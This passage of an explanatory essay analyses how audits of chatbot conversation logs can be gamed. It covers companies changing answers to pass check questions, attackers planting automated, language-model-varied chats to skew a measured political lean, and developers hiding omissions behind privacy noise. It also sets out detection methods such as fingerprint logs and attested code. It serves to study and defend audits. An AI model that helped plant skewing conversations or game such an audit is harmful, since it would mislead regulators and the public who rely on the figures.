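Here k is the number of check questions, q is the chance that the company fails to recognise one, and m/n is the share of answers the company has changed. Suppose the permitted gap is 10 points, the true gap is 11, and the auditor uses 2,000 questions, including 20 check questions, with q at 80%. A company that knows all 2,000 questions can pass by changing ten answers, and has an 8% chance of being caught by the checks. If the 2,000 are hidden among 10,000, the company needs to change about 520 answers for a 95% chance of passing, according to the researchers' formula, and its chance of being caught by the checks rises to 57%.

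However, the formula gives a number of changes that is sufficient but not the minimum. A standard approximation suggests that about 215 would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to 29%. A company willing to accept an even chance of failing would need only about 50. In the researchers' own calculations for three real datasets, the chance of detection was often roughly double, but it was still very small when one group made up only 8% of the data.

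A chatbot may answer the same question differently twice even when nobody is gaming the audit, so one mismatch on a check question doesn't prove cheating. The auditor has to compare how often an answer appears in the audit and in ordinary accounts. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 54% takes about 2,450 answers from each.

### Planted conversations

A political campaign that wants a chatbot to look biased, or a company that wants a rival's product to look flawed, could plant conversations in the logs. Anthropic considers this impractical for the same reasons as planting chats to extract secrets, mainly that conversations are sampled at random, the planted chats would have to form a cluster, and the attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates. It adds that the effort would only "move a handful of abstracted cluster labels".

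These reasons are weaker when the aim is to distort a total. Random sampling protects one person because their chat probably won't be selected, but if planted chats make up 8% of the relevant conversations, they will also make up about 8% of those in the sample. Planted chats don't need to form a cluster to be counted under a fixed label. An attacker can easily guess that somebody will eventually measure political lean.

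The number of planted chats an attacker needs depends on how rare the subject is. ChatGPT has about 250 million conversations a day, assuming ten messages each. If half a percent are political and 3% of those end in advice, there are 37,500 such conversations a day. Adding about 3,300 chats a day that all lead ChatGPT to favour A would move the measured share from 50% to 54%. An attacker who didn't know the sampling dates would have to keep this up for months, but could automate it with software.

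Annamalai and colleagues objected to Anthropic's argument about privacy attacks on two grounds: malicious actors already insert chats on a large scale, and a study's partners could know when to plant them. Both objections apply at least as well to planted skews, because these don't depend on one particular person's chat being in the sample.

Developers can make such attacks harder by counting each account once, so that an attacker needs thousands of accounts as well as thousands of chats. They can also exclude conversations in which the user asked for one side of the argument, since asking is the easiest way to get a one-sided answer. Clustering may expose the remaining planted chats, as it exposed a spam network at Anthropic in 2024, but an attacker could use a language model to make every planted chat different.

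### When the logs and the donations disagree

An auditor can look for distortion by measuring the same skew in two ways. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot favours A in 50% of relevant answers, based on so many conversations that sampling error is negligible. Researchers collect 2,000 independent donated exchanges and find 54%. The difference in standard errors is:

(0.54 − 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 2,000) = 0.04 / 0.0112 ≈ 3.6

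Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 3,000 comparisons, assuming the exchanges are independent. If 100 donors had supplied 20 exchanges each, with a within-donor correlation of 0.1, the gap would be only 2.1 standard errors.

So the two figures really do differ, but the calculation can't show why. At least three explanations fit equally well:

- The developer is honest, but donors are unusual. The chatbot favours A in 60% of exchanges with heavy users and 45% of the rest. Heavy users account for a third of all exchanges but 60% of the donated ones.
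- The true figure is 54%, and the developer left out 8% of the exchanges, all of which favoured A.
- The true figure is 54%, and the developer's labeller recorded about 7% of the answers favouring A as favouring B.

Allen and colleagues had found a similar discrepancy before Facebook admitted its error. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's data but 7% in an independent panel from the research company Nielsen, restricted to match that data. The gap could have had an innocent explanation, such as differences between phones and computers. The researchers could attribute it to the missing users only after Facebook corrected the data and the figures matched.

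An auditor can test the explanations separately. With the donors' permission, the developer can run its labeller on the donated exchanges. If the result is also 54%, the labeller is probably not the cause. The developer can also report the chatbot's lean among heavy users and among everyone else. The researchers could then reweight the donations, but they would again be relying on the developer's figures.

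Checking the sample is harder. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the list of sampled exchanges before it learns who has donated, then reveal which donated exchanges are on the list. If the sample were a random 10%, about 200 of the 2,000 donated exchanges should appear, and the count would rarely be off by more than 26 by chance. If the developer had left out half its users, as Facebook did, only about 100 would appear. But if it had left out 8% of the exchanges, about 184 would appear, which could easily be luck. If it had claimed to measure every exchange but left out the same 8%, about 160 donated exchanges would be missing from the list, which would make the omission obvious.

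### Where privacy protects the cheat

These checks depend on tracing a published number back to particular conversations, which privacy rules are meant to prevent. For example, revealing who was in the sample weakens differential privacy when the guarantee depends on keeping the sample secret. Deleting old chats protects users from leaks and court orders, but destroys the evidence needed to tell whether a labeller was wrong.

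If the noise is large, a developer could also game the audit by drawing the noise repeatedly and publishing the most flattering result. This would break the privacy guarantee, but nobody outside could tell, because the published figure would look like any other noisy figure.

Even a rule that a company applies openly can distort a result. Facebook's data covered only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, much as Clio drops small clusters. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks in the full Nielsen panel but 7% in the part that met Facebook's rule. Allen and colleagues could measure this distortion only because they had data from outside Facebook.

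Attested code can solve part of the problem, because a sealed processor can prove that it ran the agreed labeller and that the program drew the noise only once. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, could do something similar without special hardware. But Godinot and colleagues note that these proofs typically require the company's active cooperation and may need a lot of computing power.

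Proving that the right program ran doesn't prove that the developer gave it every conversation. To guard against omissions, the chatbot could record a fingerprint of each conversation in a public log when the conversation ends, and the sealed program could be written to produce a total only after receiving every conversation in the log. Users could check that their own chats were in the log. The fingerprints would have to reveal nothing about who had talked to the chatbot or when.

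A simpler option is to let an independent inspector, bound to secrecy, read a small random sample of chats. With 200 relevant conversations, the inspector could discover that a labeller gets one answer in ten wrong, but could reliably detect only a lean of about 60% or more. A stranger would also be reading 200 private conversations, and if the developer limited the sample to users who had agreed to this, selection bias would return.
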